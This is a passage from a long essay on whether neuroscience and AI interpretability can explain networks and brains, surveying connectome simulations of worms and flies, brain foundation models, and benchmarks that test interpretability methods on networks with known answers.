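A short description can also go unnoticed, as happened with modular multiplication. Networks learn it about as readily as addition, but their weights seemed to involve every frequency, which suggested a messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using a frequency analysis suited to addition. The version suited to multiplication showed a few clean frequencies in the weights, as with addition, because the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

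Multiplication modulo 7 is a small example. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so 6 has logarithm 3 and 4 has logarithm 4. Adding these logarithms gives 7, which wraps round to 1 because the remainders repeat every six powers. The product of 6 and 4 modulo 7 is therefore 3¹, or 3, which matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7.

When Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019, nobody had compressed a network trained on a standard set of photographs to much below 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand. This is reasonable evidence that a short description is hard to find. But the multiplication networks also looked incompressible until someone tried the right mathematics.

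### A long explanation in short pieces

Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be short. Nobody holds every detail of a modern computer chip in mind, but engineers can understand it one module at a time. If an explanation of a network came as 10,000 separate pieces, each easy to read and check, a person could look up only the pieces needed to answer a particular question. Suzuki and Wang assume that an excessively long explanation is not interpretable, whatever its content, which seems too strict when nobody has to read the explanation from beginning to end.

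Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researchers used this explanation to prove that the networks are accurate without running them on all 16.8 million possible inputs.

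| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Divide the network into three parts and check each fully | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what happens inside the parts | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs require more understanding but guarantee less, because the explanation doesn't account for small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose 100 pieces of an explanation are each wrong by up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. If nobody knows how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. So checking every piece separately doesn't guarantee that the whole explanation is accurate.

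The addition networks have the same problem. Earlier accounts described what goes into the middle layer and what comes out, but treated the layer itself as a black box. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that in Pizza networks the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), the score the network needs. In the network they studied most closely, this approximation was off by 3 to 5%. But without trying every input, they could prove only that the explanation was broadly right, with an error of at most 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency.

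### Why recordings of brains look simple

Neuroscientists have some evidence that brain activity is simpler than it could be. The activity of 500 neurons at any moment is a point in a 500-dimensional space. In many experiments, these points stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, perhaps ten. Those few dimensions seem to summarize the activity, much as temperature summarizes the state of a gas.

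In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) argue that the recorded activity had few dimensions because the animals were doing something simple. Their theory uses a quantity called neuronal task complexity, which is roughly the number of clearly different activity patterns that could appear during a task. Suppose a monkey makes one-second reaches in various directions, and its neurons' activity changes noticeably about every tenth of a second. That allows about 10 different patterns per reach. If the activity also changes noticeably with every 90 degrees of direction, there are about 4 × 10, or 40, patterns. Gao and Ganguli proved that the number of dimensions can't exceed the task complexity, however many neurons researchers record. In recordings from the motor areas of monkeys reaching in eight directions, they confirmed that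 the task was responsible for the low number of dimensions.

This applies to activity averaged over many repetitions of a task, which means that recording more neurons during the same simple task won't reveal richer activity. Researchers also need to make the tasks more complex, but they may not need many more neurons to do so. If the activity has no special alignment with individual neurons, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. Going from 40 patterns to 1,600 would, other things being equal, only double the number of neurons needed. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* similarly found that recordings of tens of neurons in primate visual cortex were enough to identify the main patterns of shared activity.

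Richer conditions seem to reveal more dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that when people looked at natural scenes, the information in their visual cortex was spread across thousands of dimensions, many of them shared between individuals. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* that the number of dimensions in the taste cortex of rats rose steadily as they included more neurons, but more slowly when the rats were tasting something than between tastes. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) found in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* that noise in mouse visual cortex doesn't cap how much information about a stimulus larger groups of neurons can carry.

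So the number of dimensions in a brain recording is weak evidence of whether the brain has a compact description. For example, a network that adds modulo 113 might use all 56 available frequencies instead of five, which would raise the number of dimensions from about 10 to about 112. Its description would hardly get longer, because the same four steps apply to every frequency.

### Short enough for whom

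Whether a description is short enough depends on who has to use it. A list of 100,000 numbers would take more than a day to read aloud at one a second, and nobody could keep it in mind, but a computer can store it in less than a megabyte.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made a more radical case for human limits in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to that theory, as a monkey's can't lead to the concept of an electron. McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that people are closed to the theory that describes it. In his view, introspection gives us access to our experience but not to the brain processes behind it. Studying the brain from outside reveals only physical processes, and the theories we invent to explain these never need to mention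 experience.

Even if this argument holds for consciousness, it doesn't easily extend to how a brain or network recognises a cat. People already have the concepts needed to understand each step in an artificial network (multiplication, addition and a simple function), but there are too many steps for them to follow. This limit is less absolute than a lack of concepts, because people can extend their memory with writing, mathematics and computers, and can divide the work. It may still prevent understanding in practice if the explanation has no parts that make sense separately.

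Lillicrap and Kording allow that a future AI might understand a trained network even if people never can. A machine could hold a much longer description in memory than a person could, but Gao and Ganguli's standard for understanding also requires answering questions without a detailed simulation. An AI that stored every connection in a brain and had to simulate them all to answer any question wouldn't meet that standard. It would need shortcuts, and some systems may have none that are much quicker than running the system.

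If an AI found such shortcuts, people might not be able to follow them. They could still test its predictions and try the interventions it recommended, so they might learn to repair a brain or control a network without understanding it. People could follow the explanation of the addition networks once someone had found it, and an AI that found similar explanations elsewhere could teach those explanations to people.

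## Whether complete maps and accurate predictions explain a brain

An AI might one day predict what a brain will do in a way that no person could follow. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, propose a definition of understanding that would count this as success. (Viren Jain leads Google's connectomics team, and Jeff Lichtman is the neuroscientist who asked whether anyone understands New York City.) They argue that evolution has filled brains with accidents and makeshift repairs, which makes it hard for people to find a simple explanation by hand. They suggest instead that we understand a circuit when we can do three things:

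1. Simulate its activity accurately, given its wiring and the relevant properties of its cells.
2. Predict what will change if someone silences neurons, cuts connections or alters the strength of synapses.
3. Generate artificial connectomes that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

This is a demanding version of the view that neuroscience mainly lacks data. The second benchmark requires correct predictions about interventions, so a model that has learned only correlations would fail it. Jain and Lichtman also accept that wiring alone isn't enough, and they expect AI to estimate the missing properties of cells from recordings.

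### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious place to test this programme because biologists have had its map for decades. John White and three colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, after about a decade of work by hand. By 2021 another group had mapped eight worms in two years. The original map was part of a plan to connect the worm's genes, nervous system and behaviour. The plan led to landmark discoveries, including some about programmed cell death, Lazebnik's subject, but Jain and Lichtman concede that a grand synthesis of all three has been elusive.

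In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published one of the most complete simulations of a crawling worm. They modelled 136 of the worm's neurons with realistic shapes and connections, used recordings to make the neurons' activity more lifelike, and connected them to a soft body in a simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzagged towards a target, as real worms do. But the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and many different circuits could produce a zigzag. Other groups are moving worm models onto specialised hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), for example, uses a chip that Intel designed for spiking networks.

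The larger problem is that the map doesn't show how signals spread. Francesco Randi and colleagues measured the spread directly in 2023. They engineered worms so that a flash of light activated a single neuron, and recorded which other neurons in the head responded. They did this for one neuron after another, in many worms. According to *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which uses the resulting atlas, the measurements cover 188 neurons and 23,264 pairs. That is about two thirds of the possible pairs, counting A's effect on B and B's effect on A separately.

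The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides. These small proteins drift through the tissue and act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally. The atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

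The atlas by Randi and colleagues fills a large gap, and supporters of large datasets can fairly say that it supplied the data worm researchers had lacked. But it describes the effect of activating one neuron at a time, so a neuron that fires only when two others are active together would look unconnected to both. A simulation that meets the second benchmark also has to get such combinations right.

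### A fly's wiring and two successful models

The adult fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, and researchers completed the map of its brain only in 2024. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used that map to build a model of more than 125,000 neurons. Nearly all the detail in the model comes from the wiring, because every neuron follows the same simple equation:

τ·dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

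Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. When it passes −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike raises g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory, and this change fades within a few milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires only when about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at almost the same moment.

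The researchers took all the model's settings from earlier work except one, the 0.275 millivolts. They adjusted that number so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons would activate a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). The model then predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and in grooming. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions, which is impressive for a model in which all neurons have the same electrical properties.

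Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They knew the wiring between 64 types of cell, but not the strength of the synapses or how fast each type responds. To find these, they trained a simulated network to detect motion in videos, adjusting 734 numbers shared among tens of thousands of simulated neurons. They used no recordings of neurons in the training, yet the simulated neurons' responses agreed with measurements from 26 experimental studies.

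Both models support the case for mapping everything. But Lappalainen and colleagues also had to choose a task to train their network on, and they could choose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. In Marr's terms, they started with an answer to the computational question, and the wiring and training helped with the other two. Shiu and colleagues also already knew which neurons sense sugar and which one moves the proboscis. Nobody knows in nearly this much detail what most parts of a mammal's brain are for.

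### What an untrained connectome can do

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested how much of a fly's behavior wiring alone can reproduce. They used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and simulated all 172,433 of its neurons with the settings that Shiu and colleagues had used, without fitting any parameters. Before each test, they wrote down what would count as success, and they repeated each test on a shuffled network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

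They first stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses. These are some of the results:

| Pathway | Share of the target's input | Response of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar sensors of the mouthparts to the proboscis neuron | 7.6% | fires under strong stimulation |
| One type of looming detector to the escape neuron | 6.5% | fires about 45 times a second |
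| Another type of looming detector to the escape neuron | 2.2% | silent under weak stimulation, fires under stronger |
| Escape neuron to the jump neuron | 0.5% | silent |
| Sugar sensors of the legs to the proboscis neuron | 0.02% | silent |

Seven of the 15 met every criterion. Several of the failures have a known cause. For example, in a real fly, the escape neuron triggers the jump mainly through electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, and the map doesn't include these. When the researchers added an artificial connection as strong as about 200 ordinary synapses on each side, the jump neuron fired once for every spike of the escape neuron.

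Two of the seven successes are less convincing than they look. The researchers stimulated neurons that steer the fly, and counted a test as passed if the leg neurons on the same side became more active. In the simulated body, this increase makes the fly turn the wrong way. A real fly turns towards the stimulated side because the steering neurons reduce the activity of the legs there. The simulated network was otherwise silent, so it had no activity to reduce. When it had some background activity, one of the two types of steering neuron did reduce it, but the effect narrowly missed the threshold.

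The largest error was in the sense of smell. An odour should activate 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells, but it activated 68% in the model. These cells also kept firing without an odour, which caused a learning experiment to fail. The researchers weakened certain synapses whenever the simulated fly was punished, and it learned to avoid an odour even if the odour had been absent during the punishment. Both problems largely went away when the researchers reduced the output of one class of cell to 15% of its original strength. They could not have chosen this change from the wiring alone, because it depended on knowing how the cells behave in real flies.

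Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls, compared with 18% for the shuffled network. But the turns come from a rule that the researchers wrote. It compares the odour on the left and right, and multiplies the difference by a single number from the network, which represents how attractive the odour is. When they set that number by hand in a test with three sources, the shuffled network went from finding almost none to finding 2.55 on average. So the wiring supplies a preference for the odour, but the rule accounts for most of the navigation. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the connectome computes the turn.

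### How many recordings a map needs

It isn't surprising that a map leaves so much open, as a single neuron with a connection to itself shows. If r is its activity, w the strength of the connection and g the neuron's sensitivity to input, then at each step:

r(t+1) = g·w·r(t)

Suppose the map shows that w is 1, but g is unknown. If g is 0.5, a burst of activity halves at each step and soon disappears. If g is 1, the activity continues indefinitely, so the neuron could store a memory. If g is 1.1, the activity grows without limit. The wiring is the same in all three cases, but a short recording of the neuron would show which one is real.

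Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in large recurrent networks. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for the brain. They then trained a second network, the student, to match it. The student had exactly the same connections as the teacher, but its neurons had different properties. When the student matched only the teacher's output on a task, its neurons often behaved quite differently from the teacher's, so the map of connections had hardly narrowed down the neurons' activity.

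The student did much better once it also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, and it correctly predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The number of recorded neurons needed depends mainly on how many dimensions the activity has, so a large network whose activity has few dimensions may need no more recorded neurons than a small network. Without the map, recordings from so few neurons aren't enough to determine what the others do.

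This is probably the best theoretical argument for collecting maps and recordings together. It also identifies the neurons most useful to record. But the method works best when the student's equations have the same form as the teacher's. In an animal, neuropeptides and electrical synapses may carry signals that the equations leave out, and a few recordings won't reliably correct for that.

There is also far more of the brain left to map. The largest human sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain, and its images take up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would take up more than a billion terabytes. Even in a mouse, a cubic millimetre is far less than 1% of the brain.

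### Models trained on brain recordings

Some researchers try to predict brain activity without waiting for a map of the brain's wiring. They train a large artificial network, called a brain foundation model, usually on recordings from many animals or people. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare this approach with how language models are trained. Researchers first train a network on a large and varied collection of data, often by having it fill in hidden parts, and then adapt it to a particular use.

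The best-known example is a model of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in 2025. They built and tested it roughly like this:

1. Record from thousands of neurons while mice watch videos. (According to Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, these were action movies.)
2. Train one network on several mice to predict each neuron's activity from the video and from the mouse's own behaviour.
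3. For a new mouse, keep the shared part of the network and fit only the part that connects it to that mouse's neurons.
4. Compare the predictions with the neurons' responses to videos that played no part in the training.

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same video, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every response. Researchers therefore often divide the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, r, by the highest correlation that the noise allows:

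score = r / r_max

If noise limits the correlation to 0.5 and a model reaches 0.4, its score is 0.8. A model with a high score captures most of what is predictable about the average response to a video, but it may still fail to predict most of what a neuron does at a given moment.

The Debrief reports that the mouse model was 25 to 46% more accurate than the best earlier models and could adapt to a new mouse with as little as four minutes of recording. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it hadn't been trained on, and could infer the locations and types of neurons.

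The model has helped researchers find something that looks like an explanation. For one mouse, researchers had recorded from about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) used the model to work out what each neuron responds to, and compared this with the map. Neurons that respond to similar visual features were more likely to connect, even after the researchers allowed for how close their fibres came to each other. Responding to the same part of the scene didn't predict this extra connectivity. The finding is short and easy to understand, and it would have been very hard to reach without both datasets. But the researchers found it by asking a particular question about similar neurons, which earlier work had suggested.

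Models of human behaviour are more doubtful as explanations. Centaur is a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than older psychological models, including in some tasks it hasn't seen before. However, Serre and Pavlick cite a study in which Centaur sometimes predicted choices accurately without a description of the task, which it could do from patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. People can't do a task without knowing what it is, so in those cases Centaur wasn't arriving at the choices the way people do.

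These projects are now attracting a lot of money. In 2026, Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Stanford plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this is feasible and how useful it would be.

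### The debate between Brunton and Mineault

On 11 November 2026, the Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI. They discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

Optimists can point out that these models work on new animals. Different mice have different neurons, so a model that had only memorised its training mice would be useless for another one. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes this success to patterns of activity that groups of neurons share. Researchers can find these patterns from different subsets of neurons, and the patterns are similar across individuals, so a model that learns them learns something about mice in general.

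In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human insight. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* applies this to neuroscience, and predicts that larger models, more computing and more data will uncover the principles of brain function. The success of language models is good evidence that scaling up keeps improving accuracy. But interpretability researchers are still struggling to explain these models, so their success is much weaker evidence that scaling up will uncover principles.

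A more interesting reason to think that an accurate model might work like a brain is the hypothesis that networks trained on enough varied data end up representing the world in the same way, because they are all learning about the same world. Mineault (2026) discusses this hypothesis in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* and writes that if it were exactly true of brains too, it would drastically change how neuroscientists approach their subject. They could learn a lot about visual cortex by studying a network that was never trained on brain data. Mineault regards convergence as the default but identifies four gaps between the networks and visual cortex. Even without these gaps, similar activity wouldn't guarantee the same mechanism, as Braun and colleagues showed with their elephants.

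The sceptics' most memorable evidence comes from Brunton's own group. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms don't have legs, so the walking can't be evidence that the simulated nervous system works like a fly's. The researchers conclude that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal".

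The problem was the trained network between the worm and the legs, which was flexible enough to make up for completely wrong wiring. This casts doubt on other studies that train something to connect a connectome to a body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that was given the wiring of a fly's brain and trained to move a simulated fly. It learned faster and made smaller errors than the alternatives tested, and the paper suggests that evolution has adapted the wiring to the body. That comparison is better evidence than lifelike walking alone, but it shows only that the wiring is good for learning the task. Minnick and colleagues avoided a trained connection for this reason, although their hand-written rule then accounted for much of the result.

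The untrained fly gives some support to the view that we need to model the body. The researchers recorded the network's commands to the legs during successful runs. They then turned the fly by 30 degrees at the start and replayed the same commands without letting it sense anything. It reached 2% of the odour sources, compared with 94% when it started from the same angle with its senses working. Nobody could explain the successful runs from the commands alone, because each command depended on what the fly could sense after its previous movements. A body may matter much less for explaining what a neuron in visual cortex responds to, though the mouse model does include the animal's movements as an input.

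The sceptics' other main worry is that complete maps and accurate predictions may not explain the brain. Serre and Pavlick give the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, the system of circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of planets from a false theory. Even a correct model could explain little if we couldn't understand it. The Transmitter's essay on AI and understanding says that we couldn't understand the brain, "and now we can't understand the model of the ..."

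That last point seems too pessimistic, since researchers can do things to a model that they can't do to a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends treating AI models as biologists treat mice or flies, disturbing and altering them to learn about another system. Ding and colleagues used the mouse model in much this way, which gives at least one positive answer to Mineault's question about whether accurate models can help explain the brain. But Brunton's worm-driven fly shows that a good match to behaviour is not evidence that the model works like the animal, at least when some trained part can compensate for errors. Researchers need separate evidence for that, from the wiring or from interventions on real neurons.

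### A decade of large-scale neuroscience

In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (August 2026) looked back at a 2014 book of predictions by leaders in neuroscience. The book appeared as the field was turning to very large projects. In the United States, the BRAIN Initiative had just begun to fund better tools, and the Allen Institute in Seattle planned to catalogue the brain's cells, their connections and their responses. In Europe, the Human Brain Project had a budget of about a billion euros over ten years, and its best-known aim was to simulate a brain.

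The catalogues, which anyone can download, arrived largely as promised, but the simulation did not. Henry Markram, who led the European project, told a TED audience in 2009 that if a predecessor project succeeded, it would send a hologram of an emulated brain to speak to them in ten years. The European project removed Markram from its leadership in 2015 after neuroscientists revolted, and put more of its effort into software and databases. Mineault quotes reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration, who found the results solid but thought the researchers could probably have got them from a much smaller part of the model.

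Mineault notes that the tools for measuring many of the details in the simulation didn't exist, and that the project never intended to build them. On this view, the simulation failed because it was attempted too early. Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist who contributed to the 2014 book, objected that putting every detail inside cells into a vast simulation was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations", and added that we don't know most of those details. Better measurements would supply the missing details but wouldn't address his first objection.

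The record since 2014 mostly favours people who wanted to build tools and collect data, if we judge projects by whether they delivered what they promised. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because a project that promised a complete catalogue of cell types succeeds by delivering one, even if nobody can say what the cells compute. Mineault also finds that turning neuroscience into treatments is still hard, and that methods of analysis, with one conspicuous exception, are much like those of 2014. The data have therefore improved far more than most of the methods for making sense of them.

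### What a perfect simulation would add

Suppose the projects succeed and someone builds a perfect simulation of a mouse. It behaves exactly as the mouse would, down to each spike, and responds correctly to any intervention. It would meet Jain and Lichtman's first two benchmarks and be very useful. Researchers could try a drug on a million copies, silence any combination of neurons, record everything at once, and rerun the same moment with a different intervention. The mouse's lifespan would no longer limit the number of experiments, and researchers would not need to check whether an injection had reached its target.

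Jonas and Kording had a simulation like this for their chip, but it didn't explain how the chip worked. Serre and Pavlick likewise say that a brain simulator nobody can distinguish from the real thing has met only a predictive standard, and doesn't by itself explain the mechanism.

Researchers also could not run every experiment. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, and even at a million experiments a second, silencing each pair in turn would take 78 years. They would have to decide which experiments are worth running and which of the simulation's millions of signals to look at afterwards.

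A program can make some of these decisions. In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues trained a network to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, then had a computer gradually adjust an image to maximize one neuron's predicted response. When they showed the resulting images to the same mice, the neurons usually responded more strongly than to the simple striped patches that textbooks would have suggested. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards and other complicated shapes that researchers would have been unlikely to try. This is a far more efficient version of Barlow's experiment with the black disc. But the researchers still chose to ask what makes a cell fire most, as Barlow had, and the answer doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

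Another way to choose is to look for experiments on which rival models make different predictions. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) discusses this approach in an interview with the Columbia neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. Suppose one model of a neuron responds to outlines and another to texture. The two usually occur together in ordinary videos, so both models could predict the neuron equally well, and another thousand hours of video might not distinguish them. A single line drawing would distinguish them, because it has outlines but almost no texture. A researcher with a perfect simulation could show it the drawing and get the answer at once.

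But the researcher has to think of outlines and texture first. The Transmitter reports that startups such as Edison Scientific, and projects inside Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, are competing to automate discovery from large datasets. An AI may therefore soon propose the rival models and pick the drawing. The AI would still need some idea of what the neuron might be doing, because the simulation would supply only the neuron's response.

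## Interpretability methods tested on networks with known answers

Researchers who study artificial networks already have the access that a perfect brain simulation would give a neuroscientist. If a method fails to explain such a network, missing data can't be the reason, but the cause could still be the method itself or a shortage of time or computing power.

Researchers can have all the data on a network and still not know whether an explanation of it is right. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers have therefore made networks whose workings they at least partly know in advance. They can compile a network from a program they wrote, train one until it contains a circuit they chose, or train an unusual trait into a language model and ask investigators to find it.

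### Programs turned into networks

RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those a transformer can perform, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One program reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the sequence x, a, x, b, the right answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The compiled network needs only two working parts, one that marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer that averages those marks.

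Sun and Toneva tested their method on networks compiled from six list-checking programs, and it could tell the sorting programs from the counting ones. But compiled weights look very different from the weights that ordinary training produces, so a method that works on compiled networks may not work on trained ones.

The InterpBench benchmark addresses this by using the swap test from causal abstraction as a training goal. Training swaps activity between two inputs, in both the compiled network and a new one, and adjusts the new network's weights until the swaps have the same effects in both. It also penalises the new network whenever a part outside the intended circuit affects the output. The resulting weights are close to those of an ordinary transformer, but each step of the compiled program is still in a known place.

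Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test whether AI agents can do the interpreting. They told the agent which parts belonged to the circuit and gave it examples of inputs and outputs. Their system, HyVE, then examined one part at a time:

1. Record the part's activity and describe any pattern.
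2. Propose what the part does.
3. Write and run an intervention to test the proposal.
4. If the result contradicts the proposal, return to step 2.

At the end, the agent gave each part one of five general roles, described what the part does, and stated what the whole circuit computes.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts given the right general role | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
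| Quality of the descriptions of parts (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 46 | 25 |
| Circuits whose task the agent identified | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |

The general roles are easier to identify than they look because 72 of the 163 parts have the same role. An agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better test of explanation, and the best agent scored only 59 on them, even though the circuits had about two parts on average and the agent didn't have to find them.

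The stronger models usually made sensible first proposals. They more often went wrong later, when they planned an inadequate test, wrote code that crashed, or never settled on an answer. All four models are weaker than the best available in December 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a language model with ordinary training. With Claude, HyVE's explanations agreed with an earlier analysis by other researchers on eight of the ten parts. However, the agent might have read that analysis, and the analysis could be wrong.

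### Artificial activity with known features

HyVE started from parts that someone had already picked out, whereas researchers studying large language models often use sparse autoencoders to find features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested these autoencoders on artificial activity with known features. They used 3,200 random patterns across 100 units as the features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs, each with room for exactly 3,200 features.

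Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reproduces the activity:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ total variance of the activity)

When some features were common and others rare, as seems to be true in real models, all four designs scored about 0.71, where a perfect copy scores 1. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

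When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar design, found only 3 out of 3,200, yet it explained about two thirds of the variance, so its respectable reconstruction score did not reveal that it had missed nearly all the features. The test also favored autoencoders in one respect, because its activity was built to match the assumptions behind them. Nobody knows whether activity in real networks matches those assumptions.

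### Convincing results from untrained networks

Even when researchers don't know the right answer, they can check a method by applying it to a network with random weights. If the results look as good as they do on the trained network, they can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. Some methods gave almost the same map after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird" whether or not the network used that outline.

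In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights and made copies with random weights. They trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies, and had a language model write an explanation of what activates each feature. To score an explanation, they marked words in a text and asked a language model to judge from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places.

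For the largest model the researchers tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they replaced every word with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance, so the overlap wasn't simply due to overly generous scoring.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds similarly each time it receives the word "dog". An autoencoder can pick out that response as a feature, which "the word dog" then correctly explains. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder might be describing the random network faithfully, but a high score doesn't show that the feature came from training.

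This control discredits a popular score, but it doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing. Features in later layers were less tied to single words in the trained models, but stayed simple in the random ones. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders for a trained model did much better than those for a random one on most tests involving labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated explanations. The random model did better on one test, and the paper warns that comparisons between such different models can mislead. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high explanation scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the random model's features didn't recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different start.

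Researchers have also started to measure what that score leaves out. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) introduces a measure of how much a feature depends on context beyond a single word. When a context-dependent feature was paired with a single-word feature, the measure ranked the context-dependent one higher in 73 to 84% of pairs. The paper also examines features used to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the effective features responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent.

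Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control, using a fully trained language model but a partly random autoencoder. They fixed either the features' patterns or the conditions that activate them at random values, or let each pattern move only a limited distance from its random start. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

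That is less damning than it sounds, at least for the version that let patterns move. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting pattern, which still allows:

final pattern = 0.8 × random pattern + 0.6 × any pattern at right angles to it

An autoencoder can learn a good deal through that second term, but the standard tests hardly distinguish it from one that was free to learn everything.

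### Circuit tracing

Features are more informative when researchers can see how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces an answer. They used the method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a more readable stand-in for part of the model. Its 30 million features replace the neurons in the layers that process information at each word, and only a few are active at a time.
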